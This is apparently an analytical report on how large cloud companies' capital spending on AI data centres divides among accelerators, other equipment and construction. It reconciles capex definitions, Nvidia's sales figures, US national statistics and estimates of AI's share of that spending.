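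### Comparing capex definitions

All the capex figures below leave out operating leases, but they treat finance leases differently.

| Figure | Treatment of finance leases |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's capex | Full value when the lease begins |
| Meta's capex | Principal, as Meta repays it |
| Amazon's annual forecast | Left out |
| Fitzgerald's quarterly figure for Amazon | Included |
| Epoch AI's standardised capex | Apparently included |

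Epoch AI doesn't say how it treats leases in its analysis of Microsoft, but its total of about $65 billion for the second half of 2025 must include more than outright purchases, which came to about $55 billion.

Mixing these definitions can produce odd percentages even within one company. Fitzgerald reports that Amazon's cloud business had $51.1 billion of capex in the third quarter of 2026, over 73% of Amazon's total. That share fits a total of about $70 billion, which is presumably Amazon's cash spending. With finance leases included, the total is $78.7 billion and the cloud share is 65%.

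Microsoft's annual report contains enough detail to calculate its fiscal 2026 capex under several definitions. The table assumes that Microsoft's short-lived assets cost $91 billion and that none of its leases were for hardware.

| Definition | Capex | Short-lived share |
|---|---|---|
| Outright purchases only | $120.7bn | 75% |
| Purchases plus repayments on finance leases (Meta's method) | $123.8bn | 74% |
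| Purchases plus new finance leases (Microsoft's method) | $145.3bn | 63% |
| Purchases plus all new leases | $149.9bn | 61% |

By Meta's method, Microsoft's capex would be 15% lower. The last definition is the most useful for comparing how much infrastructure companies are adding, because reclassifying a lease doesn't affect it. To apply it, an analyst would add the value of new finance and operating leases to outright purchases, leaving out repayments on older leases. Some operating leases are for offices, and the analyst should remove these leases if the company gives enough detail. To measure equipment delivered rather than paid for, the analyst would also add any increase in unpaid bills that capex doesn't already include.

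Joint ventures need a different adjustment, because a short lease covers only a small part of a building's cost. If investors in the $14 billion El Paso campus earn 8% over 20 years, the rent would be about $1.4 billion a year. The first four years of rent would be worth $4.7 billion when the lease begins, a third of the construction cost. A better method is to add the investors' share of construction spending as the work is done, then leave out the lease when it starts.

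## Checks from chip sales and national statistics

The estimates so far are based on buyers' spending, which can be checked against chip makers' sales. Nvidia's sales to the largest cloud operators equal a little over a quarter of those operators' capex. Subtracting networking sales and adding other companies' chips gives an accelerator share of roughly 23–30%. US national statistics provide a second check, but they separate equipment from construction differently.

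### Nvidia's sales as a share of capex

The supplier method is a single division:

supplier's share = chip maker's sales to a group of buyers / the same buyers' capex

Chen (2026), in *Hyperscale capex dollar is buying less Nvidia*, a chart for the Taiwanese technology newspaper DIGITIMES, applied it to the five largest cloud operators. They spent $181.5 billion on property and equipment in the June 2026 quarter, and Nvidia reported $48.7 billion of "hyperscale" revenue:

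$48.7bn / $181.5bn = 26.8%

Nvidia's hyperscale revenue as a share of the five operators' capex had peaked at 33.2% three quarters earlier. That revenue was $35.1 billion in the peak quarter, so the operators must have spent about $106 billion. Over the next three quarters, their capex grew by 72%, while Nvidia's sales to hyperscalers grew by 39%.

Capex grew 87% over the past year, which implies that it was about $97 billion in the June 2025 quarter. Nvidia's hyperscale revenue that quarter was $24.2 billion, or 25% of capex. The share jumped in the autumn of 2025 and has since fallen most of the way back, but it is still above its level in the June 2025 quarter. These figures don't support the claim in Chen's headline that a dollar of capex buys less Nvidia equipment than it did a year ago.

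The fall in Nvidia's share since the peak is weak evidence that the operators are abandoning the company. On its August earnings call, Nvidia said supply was limiting its growth, so some customers presumably wanted more than they could get. Spending on buildings and memory also rose, and either increase would lower Nvidia's share even if every operator bought all its accelerators from Nvidia.

Nvidia's hyperscale revenue rose 23% to $60.1 billion in the following quarter, according to Tunguz (2026) in *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals*. That equals 28.6% of the $210.2 billion that Fitzgerald reports for Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, but the percentage isn't comparable with Chen's figure because Fitzgerald's total leaves out Oracle.

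Subtracting the other four companies' June-quarter capex from Chen's total gives an estimate of about $16 billion for Oracle. The figure for the four companies, $165.1 billion, comes from the brokerage Changjiang Securities, as cited in 金融界's *五大科技巨头承诺未来数年数据中心等领域投入超3万亿美元* (2026), an automated Chinese news item.

The two sources also seem to treat leases differently. Fitzgerald reports that the four companies' capex rose 22% from the June quarter, which implies about $172 billion for that quarter, $7 billion more than Changjiang's figure. Microsoft's $5.6 billion of new finance leases would explain most of the gap. The next table shows both versions, assuming that Oracle spent $16 billion again and that leases were the same share of the total in both quarters.

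| Capex of the five operators | June quarter | September quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Without new leases | $181.5bn | about $218bn |
| Nvidia's share | 26.8% | 27.6% |
| With new leases | about $189bn | about $227bn |
| Nvidia's share | 25.8% | 26.5% |

Nvidia's share rose by less than one percentage point on either basis. Comparing Chen's 26.8% with the 26.5% in the last row would wrongly suggest a small fall. Uncertainty about Oracle's capex also affects the September figure, which falls by about 0.6 percentage points for each extra $5 billion.

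### Matching sales to buyers and quarters

Nvidia's hyperscale category may not match Chen's five companies. In May 2026, Nvidia defined it as public clouds and the world's largest consumer internet companies, which could include companies outside Chen's five. Three months later, Nvidia moved another customer, which it didn't name, into the category because the customer's business model had changed, and revised its past figures to match.

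| Nvidia quarter ending | Hyperscale revenue, original | Hyperscale revenue, revised | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | $23.9bn | $24.2bn | $0.3bn |
| October 2025 | $30.3bn | $35.1bn | $4.8bn |
| January 2026 | $33.8bn | $42.2bn | $8.4bn |
| April 2026 | $37.9bn | $43.1bn | $5.2bn |

If this customer isn't one of the five operators, the calculation includes its chips but not its capex. With the original revenue, the 33.2% peak would have been 28.7%, so this one customer may account for much of the apparent fall since then. If the customer bought another $5 billion of equipment in the July quarter, excluding that purchase would lower the 26.8% figure to about 24%.

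The quarters also end on different dates. Nvidia's latest ended on 25 October 2026, while most of the operators' ended on 30 September. Payment terms matter more than this gap. In August, customers owed Nvidia 60 days' sales, partly because it had given some large buyers longer to pay. If operators paid 60 days after each sale, Nvidia's sales from late January to late April would appear in their cash spending almost exactly in the June quarter. Those sales came to $43.1 billion, which would lower Nvidia's share to 23.7%.

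Some payments instead come before delivery. According to EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers' 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026), TrendForce found that some suppliers want payment in advance to secure scarce components, which can make spending rise before any equipment arrives. Using a full year of sales and capex reduces both problems, but while Nvidia's sales keep growing this fast, even a two-month delay affects the comparison.

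Server makers add another delay, since many of Nvidia's chips pass through them before reaching a data centre. They also add their own charges. If they charge 5% more for Nvidia's parts than they paid, the operators pay $51.1 billion, or 28.2% of their capex, for parts that Nvidia sold for $48.7 billion.

Adding server makers' revenue to Nvidia's would count the same chips twice. Dell, for example, sold $16.4 billion of AI servers in the quarter to July 2026. If Nvidia's products made up 92% of the servers' price, as in the purchase orders that Data Gravity reviewed, about $15 billion of that revenue was already counted in Nvidia's sales. Orders would be an even worse measure of current spending. Dell received $60.9 billion of AI orders in the same quarter, nearly four times what it delivered.

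Computing that hyperscalers rent doesn't distort the ratio in the same way. Nvidia said that hyperscalers are buying capacity from neoclouds to supplement their own data centres. It reports the chips for that capacity as sales to neoclouds, and the rent generally isn't capex, so the ratio excludes both. The 26.8% therefore covers only what hyperscalers buy for themselves.

### From Nvidia's revenue to accelerators

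Nvidia's hyperscale revenue covers more than accelerators. Networking made up about 20% of the company's data-centre revenue in the April 2026 quarter ($14.8 billion of $75.2 billion), according to gentic.news. Both figures grew by 18% in the next quarter, so the share stayed about the same.

CPUs make up a smaller share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. The company said that its Grace CPU had brought in more than $5 billion over the previous 12 months, a little under 2% of the total for the period. Removing networking and CPUs in these proportions leaves about $38 billion of the $48.7 billion, or 21% of the operators' capex. The 21% may be slightly too low, because hyperscalers often build their own networks and may buy less of Nvidia's networking equipment than neoclouds do.

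The other correction, for AMD's accelerators and the chips that operators design themselves, is larger and harder to make. Nvidia's figures leave out both, and AMD and Broadcom don't publish an equivalent of Nvidia's hyperscale revenue. For its own TPUs, Google pays Broadcom and other suppliers for parts and manufacturing, so there is no sale of a finished accelerator to count.

The gap also differs between companies. Evertiq's *AI server shipments forecast raised to 31% YoY in 2026* (2026) reported TrendForce's account of each company's plans. Google is concentrating on TPUs. Amazon mainly buys Nvidia's GB300 for its GPU servers while expanding its own chips. Meta relies mostly on Nvidia and AMD in 2026 but plans many more chips of its own in 2027. Nvidia's share of Meta's spending could therefore fall in 2027 even if Meta spends the same proportion of its budget on accelerators.

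Adding in all of Broadcom's sales to Google would overstate Alphabet's capital spending, because the TPU systems that Google sells to customers aren't part of it. If Google bought $8 billion of TPU parts and used a quarter of them in systems for sale, only $6 billion would count towards capital spending.

### TrendForce's server forecasts

TrendForce's AI server forecasts cover every supplier, so they put a rough limit on the missing accelerators. The nine cloud companies in the October 2026 version, reported by EconoTimes, are the five American operators plus ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu.

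| | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Capex of nine cloud companies | $957bn | over $1.5tn |
| AI server revenue, all buyers | $479bn | nearly $920bn |
| Server revenue divided by capex | 50% | about 60% |

The 50% overstates the share of capex that the nine companies spend on AI servers, because neoclouds, governments and ordinary businesses buy these servers too. Tunguz calculated that buyers outside Nvidia's hyperscale category accounted for 44% of the company's data-centre revenue in the October quarter. If other buyers took even a third of all AI servers by value, the nine companies would spend about 33% of their capex on AI servers.

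Higher prices explain much of the expected increase in 2027. TrendForce expects AI server revenue to rise by more than 90% but shipments by only about 36%, so revenue per server would rise by about 41%. If revenue per server stayed at its 2026 level, the extra shipments would bring the total to about $650 billion. The other $270 billion would come from more expensive systems, partly because memory prices have risen and partly because the racks are larger and do more work.

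Market data for 2026 show the same pattern on a smaller scale. The research firm IDC found that revenue from servers of all kinds rose 52% in the second quarter, to $166.3 billion, while the number sold rose 15.4%. Revenue per server therefore rose by about a third.

In August, TrendForce expected the nine companies' capex to be $887 billion in 2026 and about $1.3 trillion in 2027. By October, it had raised the 2026 forecast by $70 billion and the 2027 forecast by at least $200 billion. With the August forecast, the 2026 ratio would be 54% instead of 50%.

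Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $272 billion in the first three quarters of its fiscal year ending in January 2027. According to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), Nvidia forecasts total revenue of $130 billion for the fourth quarter. If about $121 billion of that comes from data centres, its data-centre revenue for the year will be $393 billion, equal to 82% of the AI server revenue that TrendForce expects in 2026.

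That leaves $86 billion for all other suppliers of AI servers and their parts. If TrendForce's server total excludes networking, the comparison should exclude Nvidia's networking too, which raises the remainder to about $163 billion. These amounts equal 9% and 17% of the nine companies' capex. They have to cover memory, circuit boards and assembly as well as AMD's accelerators and custom chips. Accelerators made up 48% of IT equipment in the earlier example of a site with custom chips, so half of the remainder is a generous estimate for accelerators from suppliers other than Nvidia.

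The next table uses a quarter of the smaller remainder as the low case and half of the larger one as the high case. It assumes that the five operators spend the same share of their capex on non-Nvidia accelerators as the nine companies do.

| June 2026 quarter | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's hyperscale sales | $48.7bn | $48.7bn |
| Minus networking and CPUs | $10.5bn | $10.5bn |
| Plus other companies' accelerators | $4.1bn | $15.5bn |
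| All accelerators | $42.3bn | $53.7bn |
| Share of $181.5bn capex | 23% | 30% |

The high end is less certain than the low end. Nvidia's 82% share looks implausibly large given how many of their own chips Google and Amazon are installing, so TrendForce's total for AI servers may be too low. Nvidia also sells chips before server makers sell the finished servers, which makes the remainder look too small in a year of rapid growth. In the other direction, a payment delay and a customer outside the five operators could each lower the low end by about two points.

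The 23–30% range falls within the 23–36% estimated earlier for Microsoft, although that estimate depended on guesses about how much of Microsoft's hardware was for AI. The range is below Bernstein's 36–42% for a new Nvidia site, as expected, because the operators' capex also pays for ordinary servers, warehouses and buildings that don't have computers yet.

### Equipment and construction in US statistics

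National statistics avoid some of the problems with company accounts. They count a data centre built in Texas whether Meta, a joint venture or a landlord owns it, so moving a building into a lease doesn't change the total. They also include spending by neoclouds. But they leave out what American companies spend on data centres abroad, which is part of those companies' reported capex.

Two agencies publish the main figures. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) estimates business investment in computers and communications equipment. The Census Bureau surveys the owners of construction projects and publishes the value of data-centre construction each month.

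*The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) puts the total for the three categories at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of US GDP. This is close to the roughly $800 billion that the five largest operators are spending in 2026, but the similarity is a coincidence, because Furman's total includes every American business's computers and the operators' total includes buildings and servers worldwide.

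Furman doesn't divide the $840 billion between equipment and construction, but the import shares in the article make a rough split possible. About 90% of the computers come from abroad, 80% of the communications equipment and 10% of the construction. For the increase in spending above its 2015–2022 trend, Furman assumes that imports make up 75% overall. The more of the increase that went into construction, the lower its overall import share would be, so:

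construction's share = (import share of equipment − overall import share) / (import share of equipment − 10%)

If a quarter of the extra equipment was for communications, its import share is 87.5%, and construction's share is 12.5 / 77.5, or 16%. The result depends heavily on the overall import share, which Furman says could be above 75%, based on trade data.

| Mix of extra equipment | Construction's share if 75% of the total is imported | Construction's share if 80% is imported |
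|---|---|---|
| All computers | 19% | 13% |
| Three quarters computers, one quarter communications | 16% | 10% |
| All communications | 7% | 0% |

The middle row is the most realistic, because data-centre spending does not go entirely to network switches. In that row, construction accounts for 10–16% of the increase and equipment for 84–90%. By the third quarter of 2026 the increase had reached 1.3% of GDP, or about $440 billion a year. At those shares, $370–395 billion would be equipment and $40–70 billion construction.

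Construction's share of the full $840 billion is probably lower, because the total also includes computers and telecoms equipment that businesses were already buying before the boom. If nearly all data-centre construction is above the old trend, it makes up only 5–8% of the total. These estimates are based on rounded import shares, not the agencies' own split, but even the highest realistic figure is well below the facility's 32% share in Epoch AI's model.

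### Where cooling and power equipment appear

Different definitions explain much of that gap. The Census Bureau's definition of construction includes systems that are an integral part of a building, such as wiring, plumbing and central air conditioning. It excludes land and any machinery that isn't integral to the building. The BEA has separate categories for such machinery, including one for electrical equipment and another for engines and turbines.

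| Item | Engineering models | US statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Servers and storage | IT equipment | Computers |
| Switches and routers | IT equipment | Communications equipment |
| Built-in wiring and cooling | Facility | Data-centre construction |
| Separate transformers, generators and cooling machinery | Facility | Mostly other types of equipment |
| On-site power plant | Power equipment | Power construction, with some turbines as equipment |
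| Electricity | Operating cost | Not investment |

Large machines such as chillers and backup generators are the hardest to classify, because one company may report them as part of the building and another as separate equipment. Furman's total covers only computers, communications equipment and data-centre construction, so it excludes anything in the BEA's other categories.

If $5 billion of the $12 billion facility cost at Epoch AI's $38 billion site were for machines outside the Census definition, the three categories would total $33 billion, and construction's share would be 21% instead of 32%. If all the facility's electrical and cooling equipment fell outside the definition, construction's share would be even lower.

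The data-centre construction figure also leaves out power plants. Furman reports that spending on power construction, which includes oil and gas projects, rose 6% over the past year after adjusting for costs, and says some of it is likely to serve data centres. Nonresidential construction other than power and data centres fell 13%. The statistics don't record who will use a power plant's electricity, so an analyst can't tell from them how much power construction to add to the data-centre figure.

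The equipment figures have the opposite problem, because they include spending unrelated to AI. A bank's new laptops count as computers, and a phone company's network counts as communications equipment. Subtracting the earlier trend removes some of this spending, but ordinary businesses may also be buying more than they used to, or paying more for the same machines.

Timing should raise construction's share during a boom, because the Census Bureau records construction as the work progresses, mostly before the servers arrive. Construction's small share in Furman's figures is therefore even stronger evidence that definitions differ, or that many new computers are going into existing buildings.

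Rising prices also affect the split. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, that demand from data centres had raised the prices of inputs such as memory chips enough to add to overall US inflation. As at a single site, higher server prices raise equipment's share of spending without adding any computing power.

### How imported equipment enters GDP

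Imports reduce what investment adds to GDP, but not investment itself. If a company imports a finished rack for $4 million, the national accounts record $4 million of investment and subtract $4 million of imports, so the purchase adds nothing to GDP. If an American factory assembles the same rack from $3.6 million of imported parts, investment is again $4 million, but GDP rises by $0.4 million. The investment figure is the right one in both cases for working out how companies divide their spending.

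Contracting and installation work happens mostly in the US, so a dollar spent on construction adds much more to GDP than a dollar spent on servers. Applying Furman's import shares to the same $38 billion site, with the 90% for computers covering all its IT equipment, gives this result:

| | Spending | Imports | Added to GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT equipment | $26.0bn | $23.4bn | $2.6bn |
| Facility | $12.0bn | $1.2bn | $10.8bn |
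| Total | $38.0bn | $24.6bn | $13.4bn |

The facility is 32% of the spending but 81% of the contribution to GDP, so the boom's effect on US output comes mainly from construction even though companies spend mostly on computers. The facility's actual contribution is probably somewhat less than $10.8 billion, because transformers and other electrical machines may be imported more often than Furman's 10% import share for construction implies.

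Tariffs have done little to change where the equipment comes from. The Cato Institute, a think tank that favours free trade, found that servers and other AI-related goods enter the US almost entirely free of the 2025 tariffs, largely because President Trump exempted them mid-year.

Furman finds a small effect on the whole economy for the same reason. The extra investment equals 1.3% of GDP, but three quarters of it is imported, so domestic production accounts for only about 0.3% of GDP. Furman also simulated the increase in the Federal Reserve's main economic model, which allows for effects such as higher interest rates, and the result was again about 0.3%. If the extra investment stays at the 1.6% of GDP that Furman expects by the end of 2026, the effect would grow to about 0.45% by the end of 2028.

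The model may understate the effect. In the method notes to *What If?*, Furman warns that the model tends to show small responses to any change, partly because its estimates come from calmer periods. This tendency affects the GDP result but not the spending figures or import shares, which are its inputs.

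## How much of the spending is for AI

AI probably accounts for 60–80% of the largest technology companies' capital spending. No company publishes the figure, so analysts estimate it in four ways. They rely on companies' statements about their spending, use the accounts of a division such as Amazon's cloud business, subtract pre-boom spending from current spending, or count accelerators and add the cost of everything around them. That share also explains about half of the gap between GPUs' share of the cost of a new site and the smaller share of company budgets that goes to Nvidia's accelerators.

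### Why the accounts don't give an AI share

Epoch AI found that Microsoft and the other hyperscalers do not disclose how much of their growth in property is due to AI. One reason is that AI servers often share buildings and networks with ordinary ones. Suppose a $1 billion building has 700 AI racks drawing 100 kilowatts each and 3,000 ordinary racks drawing 10 kilowatts each. AI's share of the building's cost would be $700 million if divided by power use, but about $190 million if divided by number of racks. Power is the better basis because most of the money goes on electrical and cooling systems, but either choice is an assumption.

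Some processors do both AI and non-AI work. In July 2026 Microsoft's Amy Hood linked the company's purchases of CPUs and GPUs to customers who "leverage both AI and non-AI infrastructure". When an AI agent looks up a company's sales records, for example, a GPU runs the model, a CPU runs the rest of the agent's software, and an ordinary database server supplies the records. Microsoft's revenue from one database service, PostgreSQL, rose 55% in a year, and the company said customers increasingly choose the service for AI work.

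Analysts have to decide whether to count equipment such as database servers as AI spending. A narrow definition covers accelerators and the equipment and buildings they need, while a broad one covers everything a company wouldn't have bought without AI. The broad definition gives a higher figure but is harder to apply, because nobody knows what the company would otherwise have bought.

Revenue doesn't show AI's share of the spending either. Nearly 90% of Microsoft's cloud revenue in the year to June 2026 came from customers other than the companies that develop the most advanced models. Those customers use AI too, so the share of Microsoft's infrastructure that is for AI could be more than a tenth. For example, businesses pay for more than 30 million seats of Microsoft's Copilot assistant for office work.

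Some of the spending replaces old servers, which also makes the AI share harder to estimate. Based on the retirements estimated earlier, replacements were probably between 5% and 16% of what Microsoft acquired in the second half of 2025. Some of them may be AI servers that replaced ordinary ones, and so count as both replacements and AI spending.

AI spending is even harder to isolate at companies with other businesses. Amazon's $220 billion spending forecast for 2026 includes robots, semiconductors and satellites (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*).

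### Accepting company statements

The easiest way to estimate AI's share of spending is to rely on executives' descriptions, but these are rarely accurate and precise enough to turn into a percentage. In its third-quarter results, Amazon (2026) said that purchases of property and equipment rose by $94.8 billion over the past year, and that the increase "primarily reflects investments in artificial intelligence". Because this describes only the increase, it doesn't give AI's share of the total.

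Amazon spent $210.7 billion on property and equipment over 12 months, up from $115.9 billion a year earlier, after subtracting incentives and proceeds from sales of old assets. The $210.7 billion is the difference between its operating cash flow of $168.3 billion and its free cash flow of minus $42.4 billion.

| Reading of Amazon's statement | AI spending | Share of $210.7bn |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the increase, and none of the earlier spending | $47bn | 22% |
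| All of the increase, and none of the earlier spending | $95bn | 45% |
| All of the increase, and half of the earlier spending | $153bn | 72% |

The last reading is the most realistic, because Amazon was already building AI data centres in 2025, but the statement fits all the readings.

News reports can make companies' statements about AI spending sound stronger. Fitzgerald quotes Amazon as saying on its earnings call that the majority of the $220 billion was for AWS, its cloud business. D'Innocenzio describes the money as going "largely to build AI data centers". The two claims differ because AWS also sells ordinary storage and computing.

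Alphabet's wording implies a larger AI share. It said its third-quarter spending on technical infrastructure, the vast majority of its capex, was "to support our investments in AI". Taken literally, that puts AI at perhaps 90–95% of its capex, but this is better treated as an upper limit because the same infrastructure also runs Google Search, YouTube and ordinary cloud services.

### Using Amazon's cloud and retail divisions

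Large companies report some figures separately for each main business, or segment. Amazon's segments are AWS and two retail businesses, one for North America and one for the rest of the world. Using AWS's capital spending as a stand-in for Amazon's AI spending at least excludes most of the spending on warehouses.

By Fitzgerald's figures, AWS accounted for $51.1 billion of Amazon's $78.7 billion in capital spending in the third quarter of 2026, which is 65% rather than the stated 73%. The share would be 73% only if Amazon's total were about $70 billion, and leaving out finance leases doesn't lower it that far. Wallstreetcn reported a total of $75.9 billion, apparently for cash spending alone, which would make the share 67%.

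The most likely explanation is the difference between equipment received and equipment paid for. Amazon's filings measure each segment by its "net additions" to property, which include equipment Amazon has received but not yet paid for. In the first quarter of 2026, Amazon (2026) reported net additions of $41.5 billion for AWS and $54.8 billion for the whole company, so AWS's share was 76%. Dividing AWS's additions by the company's cash capex that quarter, $43.2 billion, would wrongly give 96%, because cash capex excludes equipment not yet paid for.

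If Fitzgerald's $51.1 billion also covers net additions, and total additions were about $70 billion, then 73% is the correct share and 65% mixes two measures. OpenCapital's *Property, plant, and equipment additions*, a data page based on company filings, lists $28.3 billion for AWS in the third quarter of 2025. The $51.1 billion would be an 81% rise from that, but Fitzgerald reports 102%, which raises some doubt about whether the $51.1 billion is for net additions. A range of 65–73% is therefore safer than either figure.

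Annual figures avoid this problem because the filings measure the segments and the total the same way. The 2023–2025 rows below come from Amazon's *SEGMENT INFORMATION*, a note in its annual accounts.

| Period | Net additions, AWS | Net additions, rest of Amazon | AWS share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $24.8bn | $23.5bn | 51% |
| 2024 | $53.3bn | $32.5bn | 62% |
| 2025 | $96.5bn | $45.9bn | 68% |
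| Q1 2026 | $41.5bn | $13.2bn | 76% |

Figures for a single quarter can be misleading. By OpenCapital's figures, AWS's share of the three segments' additions was 76% in the first quarter of 2025, 54% in the second and 74% in the third. Amazon's cloud and retail businesses share technology infrastructure, which the company allocates between them according to how much each uses. Amazon warns that this allocation can change from quarter to quarter with seasons and peak periods. Part of a data centre can therefore be reassigned from one segment to another without Amazon buying anything.

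The method's main error is treating all of AWS as AI. One correction is to assume that ordinary cloud spending stayed at its 2023 level of $24.8 billion a year, or $6.2 billion a quarter. AI spending in the third quarter of 2026 would then be $44.9 billion, which is 57% of $78.7 billion or 64% of $70 billion. If ordinary cloud spending had instead grown by 15% a year, the shares would be 53% and 60%.

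These estimates leave out any AI equipment that Amazon assigns to its retail businesses. They also use the narrow definition. Amazon told investors that customers who spend more on AI also use more of its ordinary computing, storage and networking, and the broad definition would include some of the equipment for that extra use.

### Subtracting the earlier trend

Another approach is to estimate how much companies would have spent without the AI boom and attribute the rest to AI. Klein, who writes the economics newsletter The Overshoot, reports in *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* (2026) that business spending on computers, telecoms equipment and data-centre shells equalled 2.5% of US output in the third quarter of 2026. It averaged 1.3% from 2009 to 2024, with little variation.

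excess = 2.5% − 1.3% = 1.2% of output

The excess over Klein's average is 48% of the spending, or about $400 billion a year. Furman's estimate of 1.3% of GDP, measured against an earlier trend, is 52% of the spending. Klein's average includes two years after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, but excluding them barely changes the result. If spending was 1.5% of GDP in 2023 and 2024, the average for the earlier years was 1.27%, and the excess rises to 49%.

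The method assumes that ordinary spending would have stayed on its old path, which could be wrong in either direction. High memory prices may have led businesses to put off buying ordinary servers and laptops. If that reduced ordinary spending to 1.0% of output, AI would account for 1.5% of output and 60% of the total. If businesses instead paid more for the same ordinary machines, raising ordinary spending to 1.5% of output, AI's share of the total would be 40%.

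Klein found that business investment in software has kept growing at its pre-ChatGPT pace, which is some evidence that AI is behind most of the excess. If companies were spending more on all kinds of technology, software investment would probably have grown faster too.

The national figures cover every American business, so AI's share of the hyperscalers' spending is higher than about half. Klein also counted capex at six companies: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and SpaceX. Their combined capex was running at $1 trillion a year in the third quarter of 2026. That was seven times the rate when ChatGPT came out, which works out to about $143 billion a year then.

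| Ordinary spending since late 2022 | Ordinary spending now | AI share of $1tn |
|---|---|---|
| No growth | $143bn | 86% |
| 10% growth a year | about $205bn | 80% |
| Doubled | $286bn | 71% |

When applied to a single company, this method counts every new project as AI, whatever its purpose. Amazon's net additions rose by $94 billion between 2023 and 2025, and $22 billion of that increase was outside AWS. Some of the $22 billion may have been for AI, but much of it presumably went on warehouses and delivery. Klein's total has the same problem because it includes SpaceX's spending on rockets and satellites. So the 80–86% in the first two rows is probably too high, and the 71% is more plausible than it looks.

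### Counting accelerators and what surrounds them

The remaining method starts with accelerators, which companies buy almost entirely for AI. An analyst estimates how many a company bought, or what it paid for them, and adds the cost of the servers, networks and facility they need. This assumes that every accelerator goes into a typical new site and that the company pays for the whole site.

Chip makers' sales suggest that the five largest operators spent $42–54 billion on accelerators in the June 2026 quarter. In Bernstein's model of a site with Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, the GPUs are 39% of the total cost. Dividing the accelerator spending by 39% gives $108–138 billion of AI spending, or 60–76% of the operators' $181.5 billion of capex.

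Cheaper chips could raise these figures. In the earlier example of a site with custom chips, accelerators were 22% of the cost, so each dollar spent on them came with $3.55 of other spending. If the same ratio applied to all the operators' non-Nvidia accelerators, AI's share of capex would be 64–93%. The top of that range can't be right, because it would leave almost nothing for ordinary servers and Amazon's warehouses.

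The estimate of facility spending is the weakest part of the calculation. Adding the full facility cost for each chip overstates AI's share of reported capex if the operator leases the building. Estimating facility spending only from this year's chips also misses buildings that don't have their chips yet.

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that the company installs an AI chip about every 14 seconds, D'Innocenzio reported. At that rate, it would install about 568,000 in a 92-day quarter. Van Nieuwerburgh's site with Nvidia's GB300 racks costs about $97,000 per GPU, including the building and power infrastructure.

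| Chips installed | Cost including facility | Share of $78.7bn capex |
|---|---|---|
| All GB300 | $55bn | 70% |
| Half GB300, half Trainium | $39bn | 50% |
| All Trainium | $23bn | 29% |

The table assumes that each of Amazon's own Trainium chips costs $40,000, including everything around it. That figure is made up, because Amazon doesn't publish one. The cost in the first row would exceed AWS's entire capex of $51.1 billion, so at least some of the chips must be cheaper than GB300s or sit in buildings that Amazon doesn't own. The number of chips is a poor guide to spending unless the mix is known.

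### Comparing a site's chip share with a company's

Once an analyst has an estimate of AI's share, converting between the two kinds of chip share is easy. Suppose a company spends $100 on capex, of which $75 is for AI, including $30 for accelerators. Accelerators are 30% of its capex but 40% of its AI capex. In general:

chips' share of capex = AI's share of capex × chips' share of AI capex

This could explain why Bernstein's GPU share is so much higher than Nvidia's share of company budgets. Nvidia's sales to hyperscalers were 26.8% of the five operators' capex in the June 2026 quarter, or about 21% without its networking equipment and CPUs. Bernstein's GPU share for a Blackwell site is 39%, which is 18 percentage points higher than that 21%. The Blackwell figure is the right comparison because most of the Nvidia racks operators were receiving then were presumably Blackwell.

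If AI's share of capex were the only cause of the gap, that share would have to be 21 / 39, or 54%. The next table shows how much of the gap remains at higher shares.

| AI's share of capex | Expected GPU share of capex | Gap left |
|---|---|---|
| 54% | 21% | None |
| 65% | 25% | 4 points |
| 75% | 29% | 8 points |
| 85% | 33% | 12 points |

This test needs an estimate of the AI share that doesn't rely on the accelerator count, because that count already uses Bernstein's 39%. Based on Amazon's segment data and the pre-boom trend, 75% is a reasonable, if slightly high, estimate for the five operators together. At 75%, non-AI spending accounts for about 10 of the 18 points.

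Chips from other companies probably account for most of the remaining eight percentage points. Bernstein's site contains only Nvidia GPUs, but the operators also spent an estimated 2–9% of their capex that quarter on other accelerators. Spending at the top of that range would explain the whole remaining gap.

Custom chips also cost less than Nvidia's, which lowers the expected share of spending on accelerators. If a quarter of AI spending went into sites where accelerators are 22% of the cost, and the rest into sites where they are 39%, accelerators of all kinds would be about 35% of AI capex. With AI at 75% of total capex, that is about 26% of the total, in the middle of the 23–30% estimated from chip makers' sales.

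Early construction could also explain several percentage points of the gap. If $15 of the $75 for AI pays for buildings that won't have chips until a later year, GPUs are 39% of only $60, or 23% of total capex instead of 29%. That would close the gap even if other companies' chips are at the bottom of their range.

Payment terms have the opposite effect. With the 60-day payment delay considered earlier, Nvidia's accelerators would be about 19% of capex, and the gap would widen by two points.

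The site and company figures are therefore compatible, and the gap between them doesn't suggest that Bernstein overestimated the GPU share. But this isn't strong support for Bernstein's model. AI's share of capex is uncertain by 20 percentage points and sales of custom chips by a factor of nearly four, so a true GPU share of 35% or 45% would fit the sales data about as well.

### Counting the same computers twice

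AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing from the hyperscalers, so adding a developer's computing bill to its cloud provider's capex counts the same equipment twice.

For example, a cloud provider builds a site for $38 billion, Epoch AI's figure for the cost of a gigawatt of IT power, and rents it to a developer for $12 billion a year. Adding the rent to the construction cost gives $50 billion in the first year and $98 billion after five. The actual spending on infrastructure is $38 billion plus about $0.9 billion a year for electricity, staff and other running costs, or $42.5 billion after five years. The rest of the rent repays the provider for the site and leaves it some profit.

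Counting the first year's rent as part of the site's cost also distorts the split between chips, construction and power. If GPUs are 39% of the cost without rent, they account for about $15 billion, but including the rent makes their share look like only 30%.

Capex is the right figure for estimating how much equipment the industry is buying, and rent is the right figure for estimating what a developer spends to train and run its models. An analyst who wants a total should count either the capex of the computers' owners or the rent that users pay them, but not both.

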